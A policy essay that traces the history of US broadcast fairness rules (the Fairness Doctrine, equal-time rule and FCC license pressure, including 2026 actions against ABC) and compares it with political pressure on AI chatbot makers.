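# What the history of broadcast fairness rules suggests about political pressure on AI labs

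## Broadcast licenses, language models and the comparison between them

From 1949 to 1987, the Fairness Doctrine required radio and television stations in the United States to cover controversial public issues and to air opposing views on them. The doctrine was a policy of the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates broadcasting. Some related rules outlived it, and people in both major parties have used such rules, or the threat of them, against coverage they disliked. Critics now make a similar complaint about AI chatbots, saying that their answers lean to one side and that the government should do something about it. The broadcast rules left a long record of what happens when a government tries to get private companies to be politically balanced. Whether that record applies to AI depends on how broadcast licenses work and how chatbots come to give the answers they do.

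### Why a station needs a license

Two stations that transmit on the same frequency in the same area drown each other out. Congress dealt with this in the Radio Act of 1927 and then in the Communications Act of 1934, which set up the FCC and still governs the field. Nobody may broadcast without a license from the agency. Presidents nominate its commissioners, and in November 2026 it had three, whom Commander (2026), in *Judge blocks FCC review of ABC licenses as commissioner praises ruling*, listed: the chairman, Brendan Carr, and Olivia Trusty, both nominees of President Trump, and Anna Gomez, the only Democrat. (President Biden had also renominated Carr, in 2023.)

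The FCC licenses individual stations, not networks. ABC, for example, owns eight local television stations, and the FCC's power over the network comes largely from those eight licenses. License holders pay nothing for their frequencies, but in return they must serve the "public interest, convenience, and necessity", a phrase the agency has wide discretion to interpret.

Under the Communications Act, as reproduced on omb.report, a broadcast license lasts at most eight years, and the holder must then apply to renew it. The FCC must renew the license if it finds, among other things, that the station served the public interest during its last term. Otherwise, it can renew for a shorter period, attach conditions or send the application to a hearing, where the station may lose the license. The FCC applies the same public-interest test when an owner wants to sell a station. It can also impose fines,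 and for willful or repeated violations it can revoke a license before the term ends.

The Act forbids the FCC to censor. According to the nonpartisan Congressional Research Service's *The Federal Communications Commission's (FCC's) Authority Over Broadcasters' Programming* (2025), the Supreme Court has read that ban as stopping the agency from vetting programs before they air but allowing it to "take note" of past programs when it judges whether a station has served the public. So an official who cannot order a program off the air may still help decide, some years later, whether the station that aired it stays in business.

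In April 2026 the FCC ordered ABC's eight stations to apply for license renewal at once, more than two years early. *FCC Chairman Carr Remains Defiant Despite Court Loss* (Butts, 2026) reported that the reviews were not due until October 2028. The agency cited the company's diversity policies, but ABC said the real reason was programming that the administration disliked. On November 25 a federal district judge, Loren AliKhan, blocked the review, finding that ABC would probably win its free-speech claim. The FCC says it will appeal. None of the eight stations had lost its license, but ABC argued that the review itself caused the harm.

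### The scarcity argument

In most other settings the First Amendment would stop the US government from attaching duties of this kind to speech. No agency can make a newspaper print a reply. The usual justification for treating broadcasters differently is the scarcity argument, and the FCC (2026) restated it at length in a May notice reminding stations of their obligations:

1. Interference limits how many stations can usefully operate in one place.
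2. More people want to broadcast than there are usable frequencies.
3. The government therefore has to choose among them, and each license it grants shuts everyone else out of that frequency.
4. The winner gets something valuable for free. One auction of television spectrum for wireless broadband, which closed in 2017, raised $19.8 billion.
5. The government may therefore ask for something back, and treat the license holder as a trustee for the people it shut out.

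The Supreme Court accepted this reasoning in *Red Lion*, the 1969 case that upheld the Fairness Doctrine. The usual objection is that broadcast stations are no longer scarce. Brookings' 2020 commentary *Why creating an internet "fairness doctrine" would backfire* argues that scarcity had already ended by 1987, when the country had more than 1,300 television stations and 10,000 radio stations, and listeners in the 25 biggest markets could pick up an average of 59 radio stations. The FCC made much the same argument when it abolished the doctrine.

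The two sides are partly addressing different questions. The Brookings figures bear on whether the public can hear enough different voices. The FCC's 2026 notice rests on steps 2 and 3, which depend on applicants outnumbering licenses. That can stay true however many stations there are, and the FCC emphasizes this for television, which has far fewer stations than radio. A skeptic can reply that when the government gives away anything valuable, more people will want it than can have it. Both versions of the argument, though, assume that the government hands out the right to speak.

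### Four rules and two kinds of pressure

The rules that come up most often are these:

- The Fairness Doctrine, 1949 to 1987: broadcasters had to cover controversial public issues and air contrasting views on them. It applied to any such issue, from nuclear plants to workers' rights, as the Congressional Research Service's *Fairness Doctrine*, a history from 2011, explains.
- The equal-time rule, part of the Communications Act and still in force: a station that lets one candidate use its airtime must offer rivals for the same office a comparable opportunity. The bona fide news exemption frees newscasts, news interviews, certain documentaries and live coverage of news events.
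- The personal attack rule, 1967 to 2000: a station that aired an attack on someone involved in a public issue had a week to notify that person, supply a tape or script, and offer time to reply. The appeals judge Rogers called it a corollary of the Fairness Doctrine. It survived its parent by 13 years, until a court order led to the FCC's *Repeal or Modification of the Personal Attack and Political Editorial Rules* (2000).
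- The news distortion policy, which dates from 1969 and is still in force: the FCC can fault a station for deliberately falsifying or slanting news. A complaint needs evidence from outside the broadcast, such as instructions from management. Showing that a report was one-sided is not enough, as *What News Distortion Means in Broadcast Law* (2026) points out.

Such rules work partly through formal penalties and partly through a chilling effect, in which speakers withhold lawful speech because they fear a complaint, an inquiry or a penalty. In the 1980s, the FCC received accounts of broadcasters who had dropped planned coverage of public issues because they feared Fairness Doctrine litigation. Some people have sought this effect deliberately. *Back to Muzak?* (Gattuso 2007), a paper for the conservative Heritage Foundation, quotes Bill Ruder, a Democratic campaign consultant who served in the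 Kennedy administration, on a strategy to use the doctrine to "challenge and harass right-wing broadcasters" until they found it too expensive to go on. Ruder was describing what he hoped would happen, and it is harder to establish whether stations in fact fell silent.

Jawboning is informal pressure by officials on a private company to change what it says or carries, backed openly or tacitly by their powers. In March 2026 President Trump complained about headlines on the war with Iran in *The Wall Street Journal* and *The New York Times*. Carr then warned in a post that broadcasters running what he called hoaxes and news distortions would "lose their licenses" if they did not "correct course" before renewal. TechFreedom's *"Fake Polls," News Distortion, Broadcast Hoaxes and the First Amendment* (2026), a letter of protest from free-speech scholars and advocacy groups, quotes the warning.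 Carr issued no order and opened no proceeding with the post. HeWarned broadcasters, which need licenses, although the headlines Trump complained about were in newspapers, which do not.

### How a language model comes to answer a political question

ChatGPT, Gemini and similar chatbots run on language models, which are programs that take in text, calculate which word or piece of a word is likely to come next, add one, and repeat. If a user asks whether the minimum wage should go up, the model generates its answer this way, and nobody has written that answer in advance.

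The raw material for the answer is the training text, a huge collection of web pages, books, articles and code. By learning to predict that text, the model picks up facts about wages, economists' arguments, and the way partisans on each side talk. At this stage it has no settled manner of its own. Given the opening lines of a union leaflet or a business lobby's press release, it will continue in the same style and with the same slant. The mix of sources still matters, because the model produces common views more readily than rare ones, and developers shape that mix when they decide which sources to keep.

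Next, in post-training, the lab trains the model on examples of good answers and then adjusts it toward answers that human raters, or other models, score highly. This makes the model behave like an assistant and shapes much of how it handles politics, including whether it offers an opinion on the minimum wage, sets out the case on each side, or declines to answer. It can also introduce a slant that nobody intended. If raters tend to find one side's arguments more reasonable, the model will learn to produce more of them.

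Labs try to steer this process with a behavior policy, their written rules for how the model should respond. Such a policy might call for the best case for each side where people disagree about values, and a plain answer where the evidence is strong. The minimum wage is a hard case because it raises both kinds of question. Training only approximates the policy, so a model can depart from its lab's rules in ways the lab did not foresee.

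A model's answers also depend on the system prompt, the standing instructions that a company gives the model before the user's first message. Users usually do not see it. A company can rewrite it in minutes without retraining the model, and a sentence about tone or politics can affect every conversation that follows. Businesses that build products on a lab's model write their own system prompts, so one model may handle the minimum-wage question differently in two apps. The user's phrasing, the earlier conversation and any web pages the model looks up also affect the answer. Most chatbots choose among likely words partly at random, so the same question asked twice can get different answers.

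### What the two cases share

Broadcasting and language models both involve a small number of companies with a very large audience. OpenAI's *DevDay 2026 Recap* (2026) reported that the company had 1.2 billion weekly users in September 2026. A month later Alphabet, Google's parent, announced that the Gemini app had passed 1 billion monthly users, a gain of 350 million in a year (Rijo, 2026, *Gemini app gains 350m users in a year to pass 1bn*). These are the companies' own worldwide counts. They should not be added together, because one is weekly and the other monthly, and many people use both products. They also don't show how many users ever ask about politics. But even a small share of a billion people is an audience that few broadcasters have had.

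Neutrality is in dispute for both broadcasters and language models, and there is no measure of it that all sides accept. The FCC never claimed to have one. Under the Fairness Doctrine, according to the Congressional Research Service, the agency asked whether a station had made a reasonable and honest effort to air a fair range of views. That left open how wide the range had to be and who counted as a responsible spokesman. Social media companies faced the same dispute before chatbots did. In 2020 President Trump signed an executive order aimed at what he saw as viewpoint discrimination by online platforms, and Senator Josh Hawley, a Republican, had earlier proposed making large platforms prove their political neutrality to a federal agency. Some Democrats pushed the same companies in a different direction, seeking to change the same liability law because they thought platforms carried too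 much disinformation and hate speech.

The companies in both cases also need things from the government. A broadcaster needs its license renewed, and it needs approval to buy or sell a station. An AI lab has no license to renew, but it may want federal contracts, and it has a stake in chip export rules, data center permits and how consumer-protection agencies treat it. A July 2025 executive order on "woke AI" sets conditions on the language models that federal agencies buy.

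### Where they differ

The clearest difference is that broadcasters need a license, while no US agency decides who may offer a chatbot. The FCC's account of scarcity also excludes such services, because it describes the internet as a technology that does not involve "the government picking and excluding speakers". Computing power is scarce in the sense that it is expensive, but printing presses were expensive too. Labs also have no set date by which they must show that they have served the public, and no single agency to which they must show it. Officials who want to pressure a lab therefore have to use something other than a license.

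Slant is also harder to establish in a chatbot than in a broadcast. Everyone tuned to a station at a given time heard the same program, so a complainant could cite the date and hour. Stations still have to keep public lists of the issues they covered, with the time, date, length and title of each program. A chatbot produces output only in reply to a user, and its answers vary with the question. One slanted answer may be typical of the model or a fluke of wording, and an outsider can tell which only by asking many questions, each many times.

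This affects what a duty of balance could mean for a chatbot. The Fairness Doctrine required stations to raise controversial issues and to treat them fairly. With a chatbot, the user raises the issue, so the closest equivalent of a station that avoids controversy is a model that declines to discuss it. The duty of fair treatment is easier to apply, and would mean answering requests from opposing political sides with equal quality, effort and willingness. But a station could make up for a one-sided program with a different one the following week, while a person who gets a one-sided answer from a chatbot may never ask again.

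The answers are also private, seen only by the user and the company, and only the company has the full set. Rival politicians and campaign groups monitored broadcasts, but critics of a language model have to rely on screenshots that users share or on their own tests.

Control over language models is also more concentrated. The roughly 11,000 stations of 1987 had many owners, and pressure on one affected the others mainly by example. A lab that changes a product's model or system prompt changes the answers for all its users at once, whether to correct a real slant or to placate an official.

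Evidence of intent also differs between broadcasters and language models. The news distortion policy depends on whether a broadcaster meant to mislead, and the best proof is an instruction from management. If a model is slanted, much of the slant may come from training text and raters' habits rather than from any such instruction. But when a company decides to slant a model's answers through a system prompt, the exact instruction exists in writing, and outsiders sometimes obtain it.

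## How the Fairness Doctrine worked, from complaint to penalty

### From a ban on editorials to a duty of balance

The Fairness Doctrine replaced a stricter policy. In a 1941 license case known as *Mayflower*, the FCC objected to a station's editorials in support of political candidates and wrote that "the broadcaster cannot be an advocate". The agency never made this a formal rule, but it decided which licenses to renew, so stations had good reason to treat the statement as a ban. By 1947 the FCC had conceded that its position had caused confusion, and in March and April 1948 it held eight days of hearings with 49 witnesses.

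The report that followed in 1949, the FCC's *Editorializing by Broadcast Licensees*, allowed stations to air editorials again as long as their programming as a whole was fair. An owner who wanted to push his own views, the agency pointed out, did not need an editorial to do it. He could hire commentators who agreed with him, or give airtime to groups he liked. The FCC therefore treated editorials as one part of a larger problem, and it put two duties on every station:

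1. to devote a reasonable share of its airtime to controversial issues of public importance; and
2. to give a reasonable opportunity for opposing views on those issues.

Some participants in the hearings wanted stations to arrange for every side of an issue to take part before giving the issue any airtime. The FCC refused, because one side could then keep a subject off the air by declining to take part. Others thought a station did enough if it never turned away a responsible point of view. The FCC rejected that too and required stations to seek out the missing side.

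The doctrine left almost everything else to the station, which chose the issues, the format, the range of views and the people to present them. No particular person had a right to appear, because the doctrine existed to benefit the audience. The agency expected honest mistakes and asked only for a reasonable effort, so a station could pass with coverage that many viewers would call lopsided.

The first duty mattered much less than the second. The FCC presumed that stations were covering enough controversy and said it had no intention of choosing their issues for them. Its *Fairness Report* (1985) acknowledged that the agency had upheld only one complaint in the doctrine's history that a station had failed to cover an important issue. Nearly all enforcement concerned stations that had covered an issue and were accused of leaving out a side.

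### Rules added in the 1960s

In the 1960s the FCC added more specific obligations to the general duty. Under the 1963 *Cullman* ruling, a station that sold time to one side of an issue had to present the other side at its own expense if it could not find a sponsor for it. Poorly funded groups could therefore ask for free airtime. The ruling also made issue advertising less attractive to stations, since a paid spot could oblige them to run free ones.

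In 1967 the FCC extended the doctrine to advertising for an ordinary product, cigarettes. John Banzhaf, a young lawyer, had asked WCBS-TV in New York for time to answer its cigarette commercials, and the agency ruled that stations carrying such commercials had to give significant time to the case against smoking. A federal appeals court upheld the ruling in 1968. Congress banned cigarette advertising on radio and television from January 1971, and in 1974 the FCC decided that the doctrine would no longer apply to ordinary product commercials.

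In 1967 the agency also wrote two rights of reply into its formal rules, the personal attack rule and the political editorial rule. The second required a station that endorsed a candidate to offer the other candidates for that office a chance to respond. Unlike the general doctrine, these rules gave a specific person a claim to airtime, which made violations easier to identify. *Red Lion*, in which the Supreme Court upheld the doctrine on scarcity grounds, grew out of a personal attack. According to the Congressional Research Service, a Pennsylvania radio station carried a program in which the Reverend Billy James Hargis attacked the author Fred Cook, and the station then refused Cook time to reply.

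### A complaint about motorcycle helmets

The FCC relied on complaints, which any regular viewer or listener could send, instead of monitoring stations for fairness. In *Broadcast Fairness*, Rowan (1984) followed one complaint from the broadcast to the ruling.

On September 22, 1979, the CBS program *30 Minutes* ran a roughly ten-minute segment on motorcycle safety. Ed Armstrong, an engineer and an officer of the motorcyclists' group Abate, thought it treated the issue of compulsory helmets unfairly. A complainant had to approach the broadcaster first, so four days later he wrote to the executive producer and asked for a chance to rebut the program. CBS replied in November that the report was accurate and objective. In December it passed his letter to a program that aired viewers' comments.

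Abate complained to the FCC at the end of January 1980. The agency wanted to know the station or network, the date and time of the broadcast, the issue, why the issue was controversial and important, and what views the program had presented. It also wanted some basis for the claim that the broadcaster had not aired the other side elsewhere, because a one-sided program did not violate the doctrine if other programs presented the other side. This was the hardest part. A station did not have to show a complainant what else it had broadcast, and the FCC would not help anyone find out, so in practice someone had to watch or listen for a long time and take notes.

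Most complaints fell far short of this standard. Rowan found that FCC staff filed about half of the letters without replying, and answered about half of the rest with a five-page form explaining how much more the writer would have to prove. Few people wrote again. The agency was open about wanting this result. Milton Gross, the official in charge of enforcement, said, "Of course we make it tough." According to the form, asking stations to defend themselves against every complaint might push them into "bland programming".

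Abate kept going, sending the FCC a transcript, press clippings, legislative testimony and medical evidence, and getting other motorcycling groups to write in. In July 1980 Armstrong turned down an offer from CBS to tape a 45-second response that the network might not use, saying he needed at least 90 seconds. On September 17, almost a year after the broadcast, the FCC wrote to CBS to ask for its side.

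CBS's lawyers argued that helmets were only a sub-issue of motorcycle safety, that the subject was not controversial in the required sense, that Abate had not shown that CBS's overall programming lacked balance, and that the segment had included both sides anyway. In April 1981, after Abate had spent 19 months on the matter, the FCC ruled against it. The FCC counted 30 seconds of interview in favor of helmets and 15 seconds against, and decided that it could not call CBS unreasonable for thinking it had presented both sides.

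Rowan objected that the FCC had measured airtime to avoid judging whether the discussion was balanced. The FCC answered that judging the quality of each side's presentation would make it act as an editor. That worry seems fair, but measuring airtime also required editorial judgment, because someone had to decide which seconds counted for which side. The measurements were also hard to interpret when airtime came in different forms. In a 1971 dispute over Esso's advertising about the Alaska pipeline, the ads had about twice as much total time on NBC as the opposing material but ran almost five times as often. The FCC rejected the complaint, though its commissioners disagreed about how to do the calculation.

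A complainant also had to pick one well-defined issue. A 1979 decision by the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington that reviews many FCC decisions, shows how much this could exclude. In *American Security Council Education Foundation v. Federal Communications Commission*, the foundation had gone through the *CBS Evening News* for all of 1972, transcribed the reports it considered relevant to national security, and classified each sentence. About 3.5 percent of the sentences reflected the view that the government underestimated threats to the United States or should do more about them. Another 34.6 percent roughly matched the government's view, and 61.8 percent leaned toward the view that the threats were less serious or that the government should do less.

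The FCC dismissed the complaint and the D.C. Circuit agreed, with three of its nine judges dissenting. "National security" covered the arms-limitation treaty, amnesty for draft evaders, relations with China and much else, and a view on one of these issues did not balance a view on another. To defend itself, CBS might have had to review more than a year of news. The court still allowed complaints about a broad issue whose parts were obviously connected. But even a careful count showing that a network leaned one way across many subjects did not establish a violation.

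### What a complaint could win, and how often

When a complaint succeeded, the usual remedy was more programming. In the spring of 1980 the San Francisco radio station KKHI ran 135 advertisements for a ballot measure on rent control and, apparently, nothing against it. Opponents complained, and on May 9 the FCC gave the station four days to respond. KKHI said it had offered one free spot for every five paid ones and that the opponents had not sent in a tape. The FCC replied that this was not enough because the station was responsible for finding the other side. By May 28 KKHI had given the opponents 42 free spots and arranged further statements against the measure, which satisfied both them and the FCC. So the process could take less than three weeks when a vote was coming and the imbalance was easy to count.

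The FCC could also put a letter of admonition in the station's file, to be considered when its license came up for renewal. Rowan thought such letters meant little unless the station was already in serious trouble. The agency also had its usual powers over renewal. It had fined stations over personal attacks but never over the general duty of balance.

The published counts come from the D.C. Circuit for fiscal 1973 and from Rowan for the other periods:

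| Period | Complaints | Broadcaster asked to respond | Decided against the broadcaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1973 | about 2,400 | 94 | – |
| 1973 to 1976 | 49,801 | about 4 in 1,000 | about 1 in 1,000 |
| 1980 | 10,301 | 28 | 6 |
| 1981 | 5,932 | – | 3 |

These totals somewhat understate a complaint's chance of success. Of the complaints from 1973 to 1976, 36,000 concerned a single program, *Guns of Autumn*. Without those, the rate of rulings against broadcasters rises to between 3 and 4 in 1,000. The totals also include telephone calls, which the FCC did not act on without extensive documentation. In an election year like 1980, only 1,000 to 2,000 of the roughly 10,000 complaints were letters, but broadcasters' six losses were still well under 1 percent of that number. All three adverse rulings in 1981 involved stations that had not properly identified the sponsors of issue advertising,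 so none rested on unbalanced programming alone.

From 1979 to 1981, complainants or stations appealed the staff's decisions in 18 fairness cases to the full commission, which upheld the staff every time.

But the counts leave out disputes that stations settled before the FCC got involved. Andrew Schwartzman, who ran the Media Access Project, a law firm that specialized in such cases, told Rowan that 90 to 95 percent of the serious inquiries it received reached a satisfactory result without going to the agency. The exact figure deserves some caution, because Schwartzman was a committed defender of the doctrine and was describing his own organization's work. Still, the KKHI dispute shows why a station might prefer to settle. Even a broadcaster that expected to win at the FCC had to pay its lawyers, and it needed the agency to renew its license.

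### Two stations that lost their licenses

WLBT, a television station in Jackson, Mississippi, served a large Black audience whose views it kept off the air. When James Meredith was trying to integrate the University of Mississippi, the station's general manager, a prominent member of the all-white Citizens Council, urged white viewers on television to rally at the campus to stop him. Rowan cites the broadcast journalist Fred Friendly, who found no record of the station inviting a Black person to discuss a controversial issue during the civil rights struggle. Critics also said the station interrupted network news coverage of civil rights.

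In 1964 the United Church of Christ and local Black residents asked the FCC not to renew WLBT's license. The agency renewed it for one year without a hearing. At the time, it accepted such challenges only from parties who stood to lose money or suffer signal interference, which excluded viewers. The D.C. Circuit changed this in *Office of Communication of United Church of Christ v. FCC* (1966) and ordered a hearing. *Administrative Law-Community Representatives Have Standing To Challenge FCC License Renewal* (*Michigan Law Review*, 1967) explains that responsible representatives of the audience could now take part in renewal proceedings, because the agency needed their help to judge whether a station had served the public.

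The FCC held a hearing and renewed WLBT's license again in 1968. In *Office of Communication of the United Church of Christ v. FCC* (1969), the D.C. Circuit overruled the agency for the second time, throwing out the renewal for lack of evidence. The court considered the FCC's handling of the case beyond repair and told it to invite new applicants for the channel, and WLBT's owner lost the license as a result.

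The D.C. Circuit's *Brandywine-Main Line Radio Inc v. Federal Communications Commission* (1972) recounts the history of WXUR, a pair of radio stations in Media, Pennsylvania. The buyer in 1965 was a seminary whose board president, Carl McIntire, was a fundamentalist radio preacher. Local groups warned that he would use the stations to promote his own views. The FCC approved the sale anyway, after the seminary promised to air opposing views and to run a weekly discussion program with clergy of different faiths.

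Within ten days of taking over, the new management had replaced much of the promised schedule with seven political programs. The interfaith program did not air for seven months, and then consisted of seminary members interviewing one another. A call-in host cut off and insulted callers who disagreed with him. Rowan quotes an exchange in which the host heartily agreed with a caller who blamed Jews for obscene mail. The station attacked people by name without notifying them or offering them time to reply. The borough council and the Pennsylvania House of Representatives both condemned the station.

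Nineteen parties opposed renewing WXUR's license in 1966, and the hearing that followed produced a record of nearly 8,000 pages. The FCC's hearing examiner recommended leniency. He accepted that WXUR had a small staff, that other Philadelphia stations supplied balance, and that WXUR itself had aired all shades of political opinion. The commission overruled him in 1970. It held that each station had to meet the duty by itself, and that the test was whether listeners had heard both sides of particular issues. Airing speakers with a mix of political labels did not prove that they had. In 15 days of recorded programming, the commission repeatedly found issues on which WXUR had presented only one side. After the station asked it to reconsider, the commission gave WXUR the benefit of the doubt on the Vietnam War, but not on civil rights, foreign policy or several other subjects.

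The commission gave several reasons for refusing to renew, including unfair coverage, unanswered personal attacks and false promises about programming, and said that any one of them would have been enough. A divided D.C. Circuit affirmed in 1972. It is therefore debatable how much unfairness contributed to WXUR losing its license. In 1985, when defenders of the doctrine said that stations did not lose licenses over their coverage of an issue, the FCC cited WXUR as proof that they could, while noting that the court had affirmed on other grounds. Rowan judged that no station had ever lost a license solely for violating the Fairness Doctrine. A cautious station manager would probably not have cared much whether unfairness was the only reason.

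### How the doctrine ended

Mark Fowler, President Reagan's first FCC chairman, criticized the scarcity argument. In 1984 the agency opened an inquiry into the doctrine, and more than 100 parties filed formal comments. In August 1985 the FCC concluded that the doctrine no longer served the public interest, because the public had plenty of sources and the rule discouraged stations from covering controversy. It also thought the doctrine might be unconstitutional. But the agency did not repeal the doctrine, because it could not tell whether Congress had turned the policy into a statute in 1959 by amending the equal-time law to mention a duty to discuss conflicting views.

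This left the FCC enforcing a rule it had publicly called harmful. WTVH, a television station in Syracuse, New York, had carried advertisements promoting a nuclear power plant, and in 1984 the FCC had upheld a complaint from a local antiwar group, the Syracuse Peace Council. The station's owner, the Meredith Corporation, argued that the doctrine violated the First Amendment.

Two appeals court rulings cleared the way for repeal. In 1986 the D.C. Circuit held that the 1959 amendment allowed the doctrine but did not require it. In January 1987 it sent Meredith's case back to the FCC, ruling that the agency could not enforce the doctrine against Meredith without considering the company's constitutional defense.

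Congress passed a bill to write the doctrine into law, by 59 votes to 31 in the Senate and 302 to 102 in the House, with support from both parties. Reagan vetoed it in June 1987 on free-speech grounds. The Senate vote had fallen just short of the two-thirds needed to override him, and the veto stood.

In August 1987 the FCC unanimously decided the Syracuse case in Meredith's favor and declared the doctrine unconstitutional. The shift in the law mattered to at least one commissioner, Quello, who explained in *Statement of Commissioner James H. Quello* that he had always believed the doctrine was statutory, but that courts had recently ruled otherwise. Congress had also asked the agency to study alternatives, such as replacing case-by-case enforcement with open access time for members of the public. The FCC considered several and rejected them all.

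The D.C. Circuit upheld the repeal in 1989 without ruling on the FCC's claim that the doctrine violated the First Amendment. No court has ruled on that claim since, and the Supreme Court has never overruled *Red Lion*.

The two reply rules outlasted the doctrine. In August 1980, the broadcasters' trade association asked the FCC to repeal them, and the agency proposed doing so in 1983, but it did not repeal them until a court ordered it to in 2000.

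Members of Congress kept introducing bills to bring the doctrine back, but none became law. The latest that the Congressional Research Service mentions were introduced in the 2005–2006 Congress. By then conservative hosts dominated talk radio, and some of them told listeners that Democrats wanted to use the doctrine to silence them. They called any revival the "Hush Rush Bill", after the host Rush Limbaugh, according to the Pew Research Center. Opponents later proposed laws forbidding the FCC to restore the doctrine. In 2009 the Senate attached such a ban to a bill on voting rights for the District of Columbia, but the bill never became law.

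In 2011 Fred Upton, a Republican committee chairman in the House, asked the FCC to delete the leftover text of the Fairness Doctrine from its rulebook. Julius Genachowski, the Democrat who then led the agency, replied that he did not support the doctrine and agreed to start removing the text. The FCC deleted it that August, 24 years after the agency had stopped enforcing the doctrine.

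## The equal-time rule and federal pressure on broadcasters in 2025 and 2026

When the FCC deleted the Fairness Doctrine from its rulebook in 2011, the equal-time rule stayed in force because it is part of a statute, which only Congress can repeal. In 2026 the FCC began applying the rule to talk shows that broadcasters had long considered exempt. The agency was also examining the licenses, mergers and news coverage of broadcasters whom President Trump had attacked. Its chairman, Brendan Carr, describes this as holding broadcasters to duties they had neglected for years. His critics call it retaliation, and in November 2026 a federal judge found that the FCC had probably retaliated against ABC.

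### How Section 315 works

Section 315 of the Communications Act does not require a station to put any candidate on the air, although candidates for federal office have a separate right to buy time. The duty begins when a station lets one candidate appear:

1. The appearance counts as a "use" if it is positive and the audience can recognize the candidate's voice or picture. It does not have to be about politics. Stations kept Ronald Reagan's old films off the air while he was running for president, since showing one would have entitled his opponents to time.
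2. The station must promptly record the appearance in its online public file. It does not have to tell the other candidates, who have seven days to ask for time, as Wiley's *FCC Equal Opportunities Rule May Apply to Talk Shows* (2026), an alert from a law firm that advises broadcasters, explains.
3. Any legally qualified candidate for the same office may ask. Before a primary, this means only rivals for the same party's nomination.
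4. The station must offer a comparable opportunity, with about as much time, a similar potential audience and the same price. If the first candidate paid nothing, the others pay nothing. They have no right to the same program or the same host.
5. The station may not censor what a candidate says. In a 1959 case about WDAY, a North Dakota television station, the Supreme Court held that a station cannot cut even libelous passages from a candidate's speech, and that in return it is not liable for airing them.

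Just before the 2024 election, Kamala Harris, the Democratic candidate for president, appeared in a sketch on NBC's *Saturday Night Live*. NBC then gave Trump free time during its sports coverage. According to the Washington Examiner's *FCC warns late-night and daytime talk shows about political equal-time exemptions*, this was the last enforcement of the equal-time rule before the FCC took it up again in 2026.

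The equal-time rule is much easier to apply than the Fairness Doctrine was, because a specific candidate claims the time and the FCC can count minutes without judging whether views are balanced. But one interview in a crowded race can oblige a station to offer several more, which it cannot edit. A station can avoid these obligations by inviting no candidates. The duty falls on local stations even when a network produced the program and chose the guest.

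### How the news exemptions grew

Congress created the news exemptions because of an FCC ruling in favor of Lar Daly, a perennial candidate who ran for mayor of Chicago in 1959 against the incumbent, Richard J. Daley. Local newscasts had shown short clips of the mayor, including one of him greeting the president of Argentina, and the FCC ruled that these clips entitled Lar Daly to airtime. Mayors are constantly in the news, so under this ruling a station that provided ordinary coverage of city hall would have owed airtime to everyone running against the mayor.

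Within months Congress exempted newscasts, news interviews, live coverage of news events, and documentaries in which the candidate's appearance is incidental to the subject. Each must be "bona fide", a term the statute does not define.

At first it was unclear whether debates qualified as exempt news events. Congress had to suspend the equal-time rule for the 1960 presidential race so that John Kennedy and Richard Nixon could debate on television without the minor candidates. In 1975 the FCC decided that a debate could count as a news event if someone other than the broadcaster organized it, and in 1983 it let broadcasters organize debates themselves.

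Talk shows have qualified for the equal-time rule's exemption for news interviews. The FCC considers whether a program is regularly scheduled, whether the broadcaster or an independent producer controls it, and whether the choice of guests and format is based on newsworthiness or on "partisan purposes, such as an intention to advance or harm an individual's candidacy". The full commission ruled that parts of *Donahue*, a daytime talk show, qualified. Its staff later ruled the same for interviews on *Sally Jessy Raphael*, *Jerry Springer*, *Politically Incorrect* and Howard Stern's radio program. In 2002 the staff also accepted *The View*, the ABC daytime show in which a panel of hosts discusses the news and interviews guests.

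The best-known of these rulings came in 2006. Phil Angelides, the Democratic candidate for governor of California, requested equal time because Arnold Schwarzenegger, the Republican incumbent, had appeared on *The Tonight Show with Jay Leno*. The FCC's Media Bureau, the staff office that handles broadcasting, denied the request because it considered the show's interviews bona fide news. Stations can ask for such a ruling in advance, but most relied on the earlier decisions and assumed that similar programs were exempt too.

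### The notice of January 2026

On January 21, 2026, the FCC's Media Bureau told television stations to stop assuming that earlier rulings exempted their talk show interviews from the equal-time rule. It wrote that each ruling covered only the program in question. The bureau said it had received no evidence that the interview portion of any late-night or daytime talk show then on the air would qualify for the exemption, and that a program "motivated by partisan purposes" would not. It encouraged stations and programs to petition for a formal ruling if they wanted certainty. The bureau traced its position to Congress's decision, decades earlier, to keep broadcast programs from being used for certain partisan purposes (FCC, 2026).

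The statute had not changed, and Commissioner Anna Gomez pointed out that staff guidance does not change the law. She called the notice an escalation in a campaign "to censor and control speech" and urged broadcasters not to soften their coverage because of it. But stations could no longer rely on the older rulings with much confidence. Tennessee Association of Broadcasters' *FCC Media Bureau Tells Broadcasters that Candidate Appearances on Talk Programs* (2026) described the guidance as a change from how the rule had commonly been read for the last thirty years.

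Carr argues that networks had come to treat late-night and daytime talk shows as news "even when motivated by purely partisan political purposes". He has a point about the test, which has long excluded partisan choices of guests. A 2006 ruling about Jay Leno also doesn't settle the status of every comedian who has hosted a talk show since. But the test concerns an intention to help or hurt someone's candidacy, and a host can criticize the president every night and still invite guests because they are in the news. As Wiley noted, the bureau named no factors or metrics for deciding that a program has partisan motives. A station's lawyer therefore had no reliable way to predict the bureau's decision, and the safe choices were to ask the FCC or to avoid candidates.

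The notice also covered only television, although the same statute applies to radio, where many popular hosts are conservative. According to the Media Law Resource Center, ABC has since accused the FCC of selective enforcement, arguing that the agency has not investigated radio talk shows that favor conservative candidates.

### Colbert's interview with James Talarico

James Talarico, a Texas state legislator, was running in the Democratic primary for the US Senate. Stephen Colbert interviewed him for *The Late Show* on CBS, but the interview never aired on television. Colbert said CBS had told him not to broadcast it. CBS denied giving that order. It said its lawyers had advised the show that the interview could entitle two other candidates to equal time, and had suggested ways to provide it.

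These accounts differ less than they seem to, since legal advice of this kind is one way a chilling effect works. Colbert put the interview on YouTube, which the equal-time rule does not cover. It drew more than 9.4 million views, according to TV Tech's *ABC Accuses FCC of Threatening to ‘Chill Critical Protected Speech’*. The dispute probably drew much of that audience, but a candidate whom a cautious producer never invites gets no such publicity.

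### The inquiry into *The View*

Talarico had also appeared on *The View*, on February 2, 2026. Nine days later the Media Bureau sent a letter of inquiry to KTRK-TV, an ABC-owned station in Houston. The Bureau asked whether the station had recorded the appearance in its political file and whether *The View* was a bona fide news interview program. The Dallas Express (2026) noted that Talarico's main rival in the primary, Representative Jasmine Crockett, had already been on the program.

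On March 26 the bureau asked for more information and directed the station to petition for a ruling. KTRK-TV and ABC did so on May 7. ABC later complained, in a filing quoted by Poynter, that it had not asked the FCC for anything and that the agency had compelled it to reopen a question settled in 2002. ABC also argued that nothing relevant had changed, since *The View* still had a regular schedule, ABC still controlled it, and the producers still chose guests for their news value.

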